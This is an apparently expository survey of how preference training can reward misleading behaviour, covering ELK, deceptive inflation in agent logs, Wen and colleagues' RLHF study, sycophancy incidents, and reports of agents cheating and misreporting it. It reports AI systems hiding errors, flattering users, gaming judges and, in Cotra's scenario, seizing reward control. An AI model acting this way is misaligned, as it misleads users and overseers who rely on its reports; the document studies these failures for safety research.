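One proposal is to replace the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". A model that imitates people would keep a set of plausible descriptions of how they act, and give each action the lowest probability that any description assigns it. For example, if one description gives actions A and B probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the imitator takes A 60% of the time and B 10%, and asks a person for help the remaining 30%. If the set includes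 the true description, the imitator gives zero probability to any action that people would never take, and no agent with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can take that action either.

In theory, requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. Even if somebody built one, it would rule out only actions that people never take, so the agent could still write the faulty query.

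In a LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one commenter objected that the plan works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another replied that extending "normal behaviour" to a new situation may be no harder than extending a reward. The counter-argument was that people can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken some of the steps towards it. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They expect their method to allow somewhat superhuman performance without catastrophe, but say that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

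A later proposal, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), relies on the agent's own caution instead of an imitator. The agent treats a very large negative reward as possible, although the real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, it believes that a novel scheme could gain it little and lose it a great deal.

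## Why consistent human errors are learned as if they were preferences

The people whose choices train a reward model make mistakes, and the harm depends less on how many they make than on whether the mistakes are consistent.

Suppose a right answer has a true reward 1 point higher than a wrong one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges prefer it 73% of the time. If they reverse 30% of their votes at random, perhaps by clicking the wrong button, the right answer still wins 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 27%, or about 59% of the votes. A reward model fitted to these votes learns a gap of 0.37 instead of 1, so the gap is too small but has the right sign. More votes help, because random errors cancel out. A developer who knows the error rate can also recover the original 73%, because (0.592 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.73. Random reversals can put the wrong answer ahead in the long run only if they affect more than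 half of the votes.

Now suppose the random errors are gone, but every judge gives the wrong answer 1.5 extra points for a confident explanation that is worth nothing. The wrong answer then leads by 0.5 points and wins 62% of the votes, and collecting more votes only makes this mistaken result more certain.

Optimisation with a low β then exaggerates the lead of whichever answer is ahead in the votes. If β is 0.1 and the two answers start out equally likely, the best policy gives the right answer about 42 times as often as the wrong one under the first set of votes. Under the second set, it gives the wrong answer about 148 times as often as the right one.

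The votes would be the same if the judges really valued confident explanations at 1.5 points. No training method can distinguish the error from a preference using only the votes, so a reward model fits both in the same way. Developers need other information. For example, they could show judges pairs of answers that differ only in how confident the explanation sounds. The judges would pick the confident one 82% of the time, so developers could calculate the 1.5 points and subtract them if they think confidence is worthless. This works because anyone can see whether an explanation sounds confident. Developers can't build such a test for a fault that nobody has noticed, such as the blank customer numbers.

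### When judges see only part of what happened

Even judges who reason perfectly well can make errors in the same direction if they all lack the same information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that work on a computer while the judges see only a log. The judges form a belief about what could have produced each log, average the value of those possibilities, and compare the logs by that average. Real people are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

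Ordinary RLHF treats evaluators' votes as judgements of what actually happened, even when the evaluators saw only a log of it. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns how good each course of events looks from its log, and favours the policy that looks best on average. The same applies to DPO.

Write true(π) for the average true value of a policy and looks(π) for the average value that judges infer. If over(π) is the average amount by which judges overestimate what happened, and under(π) is the average amount by which they underestimate it, then

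looks(π) − true(π) = over(π) − under(π).

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the one that is truly best. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if judges overestimate it more than they overestimate the reference and it looks better to them. It shows *overjustification* if judges underestimate it less than they underestimate the reference and it is truly worse. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. To illustrate overjustification, Lang and colleagues describe a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor on a detailed account of last week's work. The advisor learns more about the student's efforts, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

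They prove that when each course of events always produces the same log, a policy that looks best but isn't truly best must show at least one of these failures, unless the truly best policy looks equally good. The policy that looks best has a higher looks(π) and a lower true(π) than the truly best one, so its looks(π) − true(π) is larger. By the equation above, its over(π) must then be higher or its under(π) lower. If over(π) is higher, the policy shows deceptive inflation, since it also looks better. If under(π) is lower, it shows overjustification, since it is also worse.

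In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. Installing the driver earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. If the CUDA installation fails, the agent loses 5 points, or 6 if it used a command that hides error messages. Successes always appear in the log.

Suppose the installation works half the time. If the log mentions only the driver, the judge thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there (a total of 1) or hid a failure (a total of −5), so the judge values the log at the average, −2. A visible failure is worth −4, so the judge rates a failure higher when the agent hides it.

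| After installing the driver | True value | Value the judge infers |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, a behaviour called deceptive inflation. With these values, RLHF would favour honest logging only if the judge were more than 83% sure that the absence of an error message meant a hidden failure. In simulations with an artificial judge, the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the theory predicted.

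A suspicious judge causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to stop after installing the driver and collect 1 point. If the judge is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure, the judge values stopping at −4.4. Trying CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5, and the judge values it correctly, so RLHF selects it. The agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, only because this proves that it isn't hiding a failure. This behavior is called overjustification, and a judge who distrusts everything would encourage it.

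### When developers can recover the true reward

The learning method is partly at fault in these examples because it assumes that judges saw everything. Lang and colleagues ask what developers could learn if they knew exactly what the judges believed when they saw each log.

Sometimes they could recover everything they need. In a second example, an agent installs Python, worth 1 point, and may then install NumPy, a mathematical library worth another 5. By default, the NumPy installer reports only errors, so a successful install produces the same log as stopping after Python. A judge who is 90% sure that a log without errors means NumPy was installed values that log at 5.5 points. Ordinary RLHF then trains the agent to stop after Python, because the judge will probably assume it installed NumPy too. If the judge is only 10% sure, the agent learns to print a long report that the judge would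 rather not read.

Every other log in this example has only one explanation, so developers can learn from comparisons among those logs that stopping after Python is worth 1, up to an added constant. If they also know that the judge's belief is 90%, they can calculate the correct value of a silent success, which is (5.5 − 0.1 × 1) / 0.9 = 6.

A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that would have hidden an error. If the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely, the votes depend only on the average of their values. The true value is 11 in both cases, but values of 1 without the command and 21 with it would produce the same votes. An agent trained on those incorrect values would use the command to get the 21 points, and no number of further comparisons would correct it.

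According to the general theorem, developers can recover the true values, up to a constant, if and only if every change to the rewards of individual states that alters the value of some course of events also alters the judge's average for at least one log. Otherwise, several sets of values fit the votes, and developers need further assumptions to choose among them. Some of those sets would produce a worse policy than ordinary RLHF.

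Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had gone wrong. It produced the best policy in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck because the votes had not determined which policy was best. They also prove that when the true values are recoverable, a small enough error in what developers assume about the judge's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

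The practical difficulty is finding out what judges believe, because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody has a belief about the complete state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what judges expect about the few features that matter to them, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) explores modelling judges' beliefs as a way to supervise more capable systems. If nobody on a project has thought of a fault, such as the blank customer numbers, the developers will leave it out of their model of the judges.

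### Asking the model what happened

Instead of working out what the judges believe, developers could let them ask the model what it did. But the judges would need a reason to trust its answers, and *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training might not provide one.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor uses recent camera footage to predict what the camera will show if the system takes a proposed series of actions. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage people approve of. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and some would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera while the footage still looked fine.

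To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a second output, the reporter, which takes those calculations as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers would train it on simple scenes where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly about scenes that people can't understand.

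At least two kinds of reporter could do well in this training. Christiano and colleagues call the honest kind the direct translator. It finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into words. Another kind, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the predicted footage and gives that answer. Both report obvious tampering. But when a plan fools people completely, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe, and a system that relied on its answers would again favour such plans.

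The honest reporter and the simulator give the same answers and have the same loss wherever people label the scenes correctly, but only the simulator reproduces people's predictable mistakes. Suppose 50 of 10,000 labels are wrong because people missed the same trick, and each reporter gives its own answer a probability of 99%. Each wrong label adds 4.6 to the honest reporter's total loss and 0.01 to the simulator's. The honest reporter's total loss is therefore about 230 higher, an average difference of only 0.023 per label. Fifty random mistakes would not have this effect, because the simulator couldn't predict them either.

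Better labels don't obviously remove the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault and deliberately try to fool observers. The operator knows what happened and can correctly label scenes that an observer would get wrong. Training would then penalize a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates a more thorough observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. If AI assistants help the operator find new tricks, a reporter could simulate a person with that help. Each improvement usefully extends the range of scenes where the reporter has to be right, but the simulator can still fail on anything the best-informed labeller doesn't understand.

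### Whether training would find the simulator

The comparison of losses follows from how the loss works, but it doesn't establish which reporter a network will learn, since many functions can fit the same labels and training finds only one. Christiano and colleagues say the outcome isn't obvious even when every label is right.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" finds it initially plausible that training would produce an honest reporter, but pretraining could make a human simulator easier to learn too. The predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, so reporting its location may be the most natural way to answer. Similarly, a language model that has learned a great deal about the world in pretraining might need only a few examples to connect that knowledge with the question. But a model trained on human text has also learned what people believe and how they reason, and a reporter could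 use that knowledge just as readily to predict what a human would answer.

The honest reporter might also be simpler than the simulator. It only has to capture how the predictor represents a few concepts, such as the diamond and the room, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. Developers could then favour the honest reporter by penalising complexity during training. This could fail if the predictor's model of the world is enormous and unlike ours. If the predictor represents the vault atom by atom, a reporter that translates this into "the diamond is in the room" could be more complex than one that simulates a person, because a person's model of the world stays the same size however large the predictor becomes.

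A penalty on computing time has a similar problem, though Christiano and colleagues consider it more promising. The honest reporter can reuse conclusions the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to redo a person's reasoning from the footage. The honest reporter keeps this advantage only if the training questions make that reasoning slow.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another idea, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator's answers depend only on what people could see, so they may vary less than honest answers do. But a simulator could pass this test by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the footage. Its answers would then vary more without being any more honest.

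These counterexamples show that no known method guarantees honesty, but honesty could still be the usual result. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal as soon as they could imagine any plausible way for it to fail, however unlikely. They describe some of their own arguments as far from watertight, and in 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024. Researchers have since trained strong models on weak supervisors' labels to find out how real networks behave when their labels are flawed.

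### Removing the errors

The simulator gets a lower loss only because the labels contain predictable mistakes, so developers could try to remove those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this. They think the fundamental obstacle is more likely to be what a network learns from perfect labels, although they note that others, including Yudkowsky, have seen the errors as the main problem.

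Their first suggestion is to penalise an answer only when a person is sure that some alternative is better, instead of asking the reporter to match human answers exactly. An honest answer that surprised people would then be penalised only if they were confident and wrong. Developers could also train an AI critic to point out how a person might be mistaken. If the critic often leaves people unsure, developers can drop those scenes, as long as enough clear ones remain.

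The tolerable error rate depends on how much data the reporter needs. If it can learn honesty from 10,000 examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. If it needs a billion, labelling every example carefully enough would be far too expensive. Developers could then look for the few labels that do most to push the reporter towards simulation, and check or discard only those. But this assumes that the network would have learned the honest reporter without those labels. If it would learn the simulator even from perfect labels, developers would have no such labels to find.

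All of this concerns errors that people can find by looking harder or with help. If the critic can't explain a problem in terms people understand, they will remain confident in their mistaken judgement. Developers can train only on scenes that people understand, but they then rely on the reporter to generalise to the other scenes, and whether it will do so was uncertain to begin with.

### A model that understands its own training

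The human simulator considers each question separately and gives the answer a person would find most convincing. Christiano and colleagues call this a "myopic" way of playing the training game. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra considered what would happen if a model played the game with full knowledge of its situation.

In her scenario, a developer trains one powerful network on many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, writing novels and playing games, and uses human feedback to reward good work. Suppose the model comes to understand that it is in training, that people score its work, and what they tend to get wrong. If the judges make predictable mistakes on 2% of tasks, a model that always does what they would want if fully informed earns approval on the other 98%. A model that aims for approval does the same honest work on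 those 98% and gives the judges what they mistakenly prefer on the rest. It earns more reward, and people who look only at approved work can't tell the two models apart.

Penalising the misleading answers that judges discover may not help, because the model could learn only to avoid getting caught, as Byrnes also warns. Cotra worries that such a model would behave well as long as people controlled its rewards, but would have reason to take that control from them once it was able to.

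The argument assumes that training with human feedback is enough, without major new ideas, to produce AI that can transform science and technology. It also assumes that the developer is racing to build the most powerful system it can, and that its safety measures go little further than correcting bad behaviour it happens to see. Finally, it assumes that the model understands its situation well enough to predict its judges, and that the judges make mistakes the model can exploit. Cotra presents the danger as likely without specific countermeasures, so the argument does not cover a developer that trains its models differently or supervises them better.

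Even if the assumptions hold, it is still conjecture that training would produce a model that wants approval just because such a model would earn more reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever calculations led to rewarded answers, rather than comparing every possible model and keeping the one with the highest score. An honest model that never tries a misleading answer therefore gets no reward for misleading anyone. But each time the judges wrongly reject an honest answer, training slightly weakens whatever produced it, and a model that tries many different answers will sometimes mislead the judges by accident and earn a reward for it. Both effects create some pressure away from honesty, and researchers have measured cases in which preference training made answers more misleading to judges. Whether that pressure produces a few bad habits or a general aim of winning approval depends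 on how networks generalise, which no theorem covers.

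## Evidence that preference training misleads human judges

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's comparisons of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it had a grip. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

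This trick was easy to discover because a second camera would have shown that the hand held nothing. A misleading argument or program is harder to expose, so researchers have looked for similar tricks by testing language models on tasks with known answers.

### Questions and programs under time pressure

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared true quality, human approval and trained reward on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, then argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer to each question. In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve puzzles. A program counted as correct only if it passed every benchmark test for that puzzle. Each puzzle had 34 tests on average.

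The models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, had about 7 billion parameters each. Wen and colleagues trained both with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with PPO. They trained two versions of the reading model. One used a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question. The other used a general reward model, trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.

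Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, judges had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between two judges (0.63).

They then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes per answer, with access to the passage, or ten minutes per program, when they could write and run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. Each task used 250 questions or problems.

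Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. In the table, "wrong outputs approved" covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
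| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the reward, made more errors after the training, so a few gullible people can't explain the results. Reduced effort can't explain them either, because the judges used the full three minutes on the answers in both conditions, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the training.

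### What the models learned to do

Before reinforcement learning, the reading model often argued badly for wrong answers. It might switch from defending one answer to defending the other, or invent irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more relevant. In one case, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and a judge cited them as a reason to agree. It also selectively quoted real sentences from a passage, which could mislead even a judge who looked them up.

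The programming model's wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The judges therefore relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but a judge could find the error because the code was clearly laid out.

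As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on a perfect reward, which depended only on whether an answer was right or a program passed every test. Correctness rose, and judges approved far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, judges often said they were unsure because many of the explanations were unconvincing. These results suggest that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the misleading behaviour.

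The experiment also tested a method for detecting deliberate sabotage. Other researchers had trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a model built to sabotage code, and it separated good programs from bad ones almost perfectly. A similar classifier did little better than chance on the programs from this experiment. A detector that works on deliberate sabotage may therefore miss errors that a model has learned to make convincing.

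### How much the experiment proves

The judges had three minutes for a passage that would take most people about fifteen minutes to read. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the skill of the judges, so we don't know how many of the false approvals would have disappeared with an hour per question. The models were small even by 2024 standards. The programming reward was also easier to exploit than a group of people would be, because it always used the same two tests for a given problem, while people choose different ones. But the programs also passed the judges' own tests, which were not used in training.

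*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, raises a more serious objection about how the models were trained. They examined the code and found that during reinforcement learning the reading model was given only the opening of each story, cut to fit a limit of 482 tokens. They asked GPT-4o whether these openings contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that about 88% of the training examples did not. A reader who got the other 12% right and guessed the rest would score only 56%. The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

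Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%.

The gain in accuracy depended on the full story. When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance. They report that reward hacking disappeared even then, but they did not test whether the new model or the new prompts removed it. They also define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls. Judges can also be misled when their approval rises and accuracy stays the same, which is roughly what Wen and colleagues found. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the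 human part of that study, so nobody knows whether their models would have misled the judges.

In a reply published with the critique, members of Wen's team said they had left out the story deliberately, to simulate judges who have no time to check a long text. They added that popular training software often cuts long inputs, and that they had never rewarded deception directly. A reader pointed out in a comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that the original paper had presented its training as standard practice and that later papers had cited it as a natural example.

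The critics are right that the reading experiment is a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF misleads people, because a competent developer would give the reward model the text it is supposed to judge. The experiment is more informative about tasks that nobody can check, where a reward model fitted to the verdicts of experts who can't tell which answer is right would also have to rely on how an argument sounds. The comparison is still imperfect because the reading model usually had no way to determine the right answer, so it could learn little except persuasion. A model with more information than its judges could learn to give the right answer and argue well for it, provided that this earns at least as much approval.

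The programming result has held up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the training had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. They also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in commercial products trained on user feedback.

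### Agreeing with the user

The best-documented example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear even when it is wrong. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that RLHF made models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised a text more when users said they had written it, abandoned correct answers when asked "are you sure?", tended to give answers that users had hinted at, and repeated users' mistakes.

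Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause of sycophancy in Anthropic's preference data. They found that both people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Wen and colleagues point out that the model that wrote the sycophantic answers for the human study had instructions to deceive people. The study therefore shows that people can fall for such answers, but not that ordinary training produces equally persuasive ones.

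Optimisation with a low β exaggerates even a weak preference for agreement. If two answers are equally likely initially and annotators choose the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time, the best policy with a β of 0.1 gives that answer 88% of the time. In 2026, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia at Harvard analysed how RLHF amplifies this kind of bias and derived a correction that subtracts reward for unwarranted agreement. To use the correction, a developer has to know which agreement is unwarranted. This is easy to judge if the user has made an arithmetic mistake, but hard if the user is an expert on an open question.

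Other researchers have tried to reduce sycophancy by changing the models themselves. Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned models on artificial conversations in which the right answer did not depend on the user's opinion, which reduced sycophancy on new prompts. In 2024, Chen and colleagues identified the attention heads (components that move information between parts of a text) that contributed most to sycophancy. They reduced it by retraining fewer than 4% of a model's heads, with little loss of other abilities. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponded to sycophancy. They could use it to flag training data likely to cause sycophancy, and to reduce sycophancy while the model was running. These interventions show which parts of a model produce sycophancy. They are weaker evidence about how much of it came from human preferences,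 since models may also learn it from pretraining text in which people agree with each other.

Measured rates of sycophancy depend heavily on what researchers count. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, found an overall rate of 58% for versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on mathematical and medical questions, but this includes cases where the model changed a wrong answer to a right one under pressure from the user. In BrokenMath, which gives models plausible but false mathematical claims to prove, the best model went along with them 29% of the time. Developers can reduce sycophancy once they measure it. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions.

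People don't always reward flattery. In a 2024 randomised study, María Victoria Carro found that participants trusted a sycophantic assistant less. People may therefore prefer agreement only when they don't notice the flattery. However, in a mathematical model by researchers at MIT and the University of Washington, a sufficiently sycophantic assistant can lead even a perfectly rational user to false beliefs, and warning the user in advance does not fully prevent this.

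### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. Users shared conversations in which it congratulated someone for stopping their psychiatric medication. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained and tested the update.

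OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with changes involving memory and newer data, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have contributed to the problem in combination. The episode is good evidence that changes to training can make a deployed model much more sycophantic, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal.

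Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests, asked experts to talk to the model and gave it to a small number of users. The automated tests looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The users liked the new version. Some of the experts thought its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

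The trial with users was a weak check because it relied on much the same judgement as the new reward. If people give a thumbs-up to a flattering answer, they will probably also prefer the flattering model in a side-by-side comparison.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter note from that week, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models before release, give more weight to the impressions of expert testers, and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to stop a launch even when the metrics are good.

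People outside the company noticed the flattery within days. Flattery is easy to recognise in someone else's conversation, even if the person receiving it enjoys it. An error in a long proof or a large program would not become obvious from screenshots posted by users.

### Overselling on work that is hard to check

Newer models do much of their work as agents, over many steps that nobody watches. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research wrote that when he gave models very difficult, long-running tasks, they quite often cheated and did not make this clear in their reports. Other copies of the model that continued the work often failed to mention the cheating too, which Greenblatt suspects is partly because the misleading reports had convinced them. His broader impression is that models are improving faster at making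 their work look good than at doing it, especially where the work is hard to check.

Optimising for approval would produce this pattern, but the evidence is one expert's experience rather than a controlled comparison. The cause is also unclear, because reinforcement learning with automatic tests can reward cheating just as human judges can, and public evidence doesn't distinguish between these two causes for these models.

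An AI laboratory employee who commented on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* praised the post and did not dispute its specific claims, but thought it left out the good news. The employee argued that current models don't plan their behaviour around how training will score them, and that they generally admit their mistakes when asked directly. The employee added that thoughtful safety researchers had expected models this capable to behave worse. Greenblatt agreed that models usually admit mistakes when asked, and had not seen recent Claude models make serious efforts to cover them up, but he was less sure about some of OpenAI's models. He also said he had been wrong to expect that companies would not release models that cheat this visibly. He had thought the problem would be easy to train away.

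If models do admit cheating when asked, asking them is an easy safeguard, and developers could do it routinely before anyone approves a report. Asking would not help with honest mistakes. Another commenter worried that honest mistakes may be the greater danger, because people can see cheating in everyday use and will press companies to remove it. A model that no longer cheats could still produce solutions to hard research problems that look right but are wrong, because the problems are too difficult for it.

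### Persuasion and judgement

Recent models are also very persuasive when asked to be. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, most of whom discussed British policy questions by text with a person or an AI. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

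The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. The AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. In another experiment, which measured real donations to Save the Children, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers.

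The study measured whether people changed their minds or gave money, not whether they judged anything correctly. Most policy questions have no agreed answer, and someone who learns a relevant fact may be right to change their view. The models also had instructions to persuade, which an assistant answering an analyst's question normally lacks. So we can't use these results to estimate how often a judge would approve a wrong answer, or to determine whether preference training made the models persuasive.

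They do suggest why judges might struggle. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can supply. A judge with three minutes can check only a few claims, so if an answer makes thirty, most will go unchecked. Developers could test whether judges approve fewer wrong answers when the answers are shorter.

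## A direct test with both demonstrations and comparisons unreliable

People who find a task too hard usually write poor demonstrations and also judge other answers poorly. The experiments on misled judges dealt only with judging. Ye and colleagues made both kinds of supervision unreliable in one experiment and measured what each stage of training added.

### Small models as supervisors

In most runs, a small language model supervised a larger one. The researchers produced flawed demonstrations by fine-tuning the small model on correct solutions and having it answer new prompts, many of which it got wrong. They produced flawed comparisons by training a second copy of the small model as a judge. The judge learned to pick a correct solution over a worse answer from a partly trained version of the model that wrote the demonstrations.

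The models were Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. The first of the three tasks, GSM8K, consists of math word problems with numerical answers. BIRD requires database queries in SQL, like the analyst's, and a program checks whether each query returns the right result on a test database. SaferPaca mixes ordinary instructions with unsafe requests that the model should refuse, and GPT-4o compares the model's answers with reference answers. On GSM8K, the 2B model supervised the 7B model, and in a separate run the 7B model supervised the 70B model. The 2B model supervised the 70B model on BIRD and the 7B model on SaferPaca.

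"True quality" is measured most reliably on GSM8K, where each answer is checked against a known correct one. On BIRD, the contractor's faulty query would be marked correct if the test database contained no blank customer numbers.

A small model is a better stand-in for a struggling person than random noise, because the same gap in its ability causes similar mistakes on many prompts. The demonstrator and the judge also started from the same pretrained model, so they may share blind spots, just as a contractor who doesn't know about the problem with blanks would miss it both when writing queries and when judging them.

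### What each stage added

In all four pairings, the larger model did better on new prompts than the small model whose answers it had learned from. The same happened in earlier experiments with weak supervisors on classification tasks. But the larger model did much better still when it learned from correct demonstrations, so it had lost a good deal of its ability by copying the small model's errors.

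Outperforming a weak demonstrator is an easy standard to meet. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which fine-tuning on erroneous human supervision left models worse than before.

Ye and colleagues then ran several rounds of DPO. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, the judge compared them in pairs, and training used only the 15% of comparisons in which the judge was most confident. When the 2B model supervised the 7B model on GSM8K, training on the selected comparisons gave 36% accuracy after one round, compared with 32% for training on all of them. But DPO added little or nothing to the gains from fine-tuning, and sometimes made the model worse.

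To find out which kind of supervision caused the problem, the researchers replaced the judge on GSM8K with a program that checked both answers against the known solution and always picked the better one. With this change, DPO improved both the model that had learned from flawed demonstrations and a model fine-tuned only on the correct demonstrations from that set. DPO can therefore correct some errors a model learned from demonstrations if the comparisons are right.

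These runs did not include a fourth combination, correct demonstrations with unreliable comparisons. The experiment therefore shows that unreliable comparisons were necessary for DPO's failure, but not whether they would have been enough on their own.

### The dilemma over the penalty

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to overoptimisation, which developers normally limit with the KL penalty. On GSM8K, they varied the penalty's coefficient, β, from 0.01 to 10 with three sets of comparisons: all correct, all from the weak judge, and half of each. With correct comparisons, a weaker penalty gave better results. With the weak judge's comparisons, a weak penalty made the model worse than before DPO, and only a narrow range of strong penalties improved it. But a strong penalty also keeps the model close to the one trained on flawed demonstrations, and that model needs large changes.

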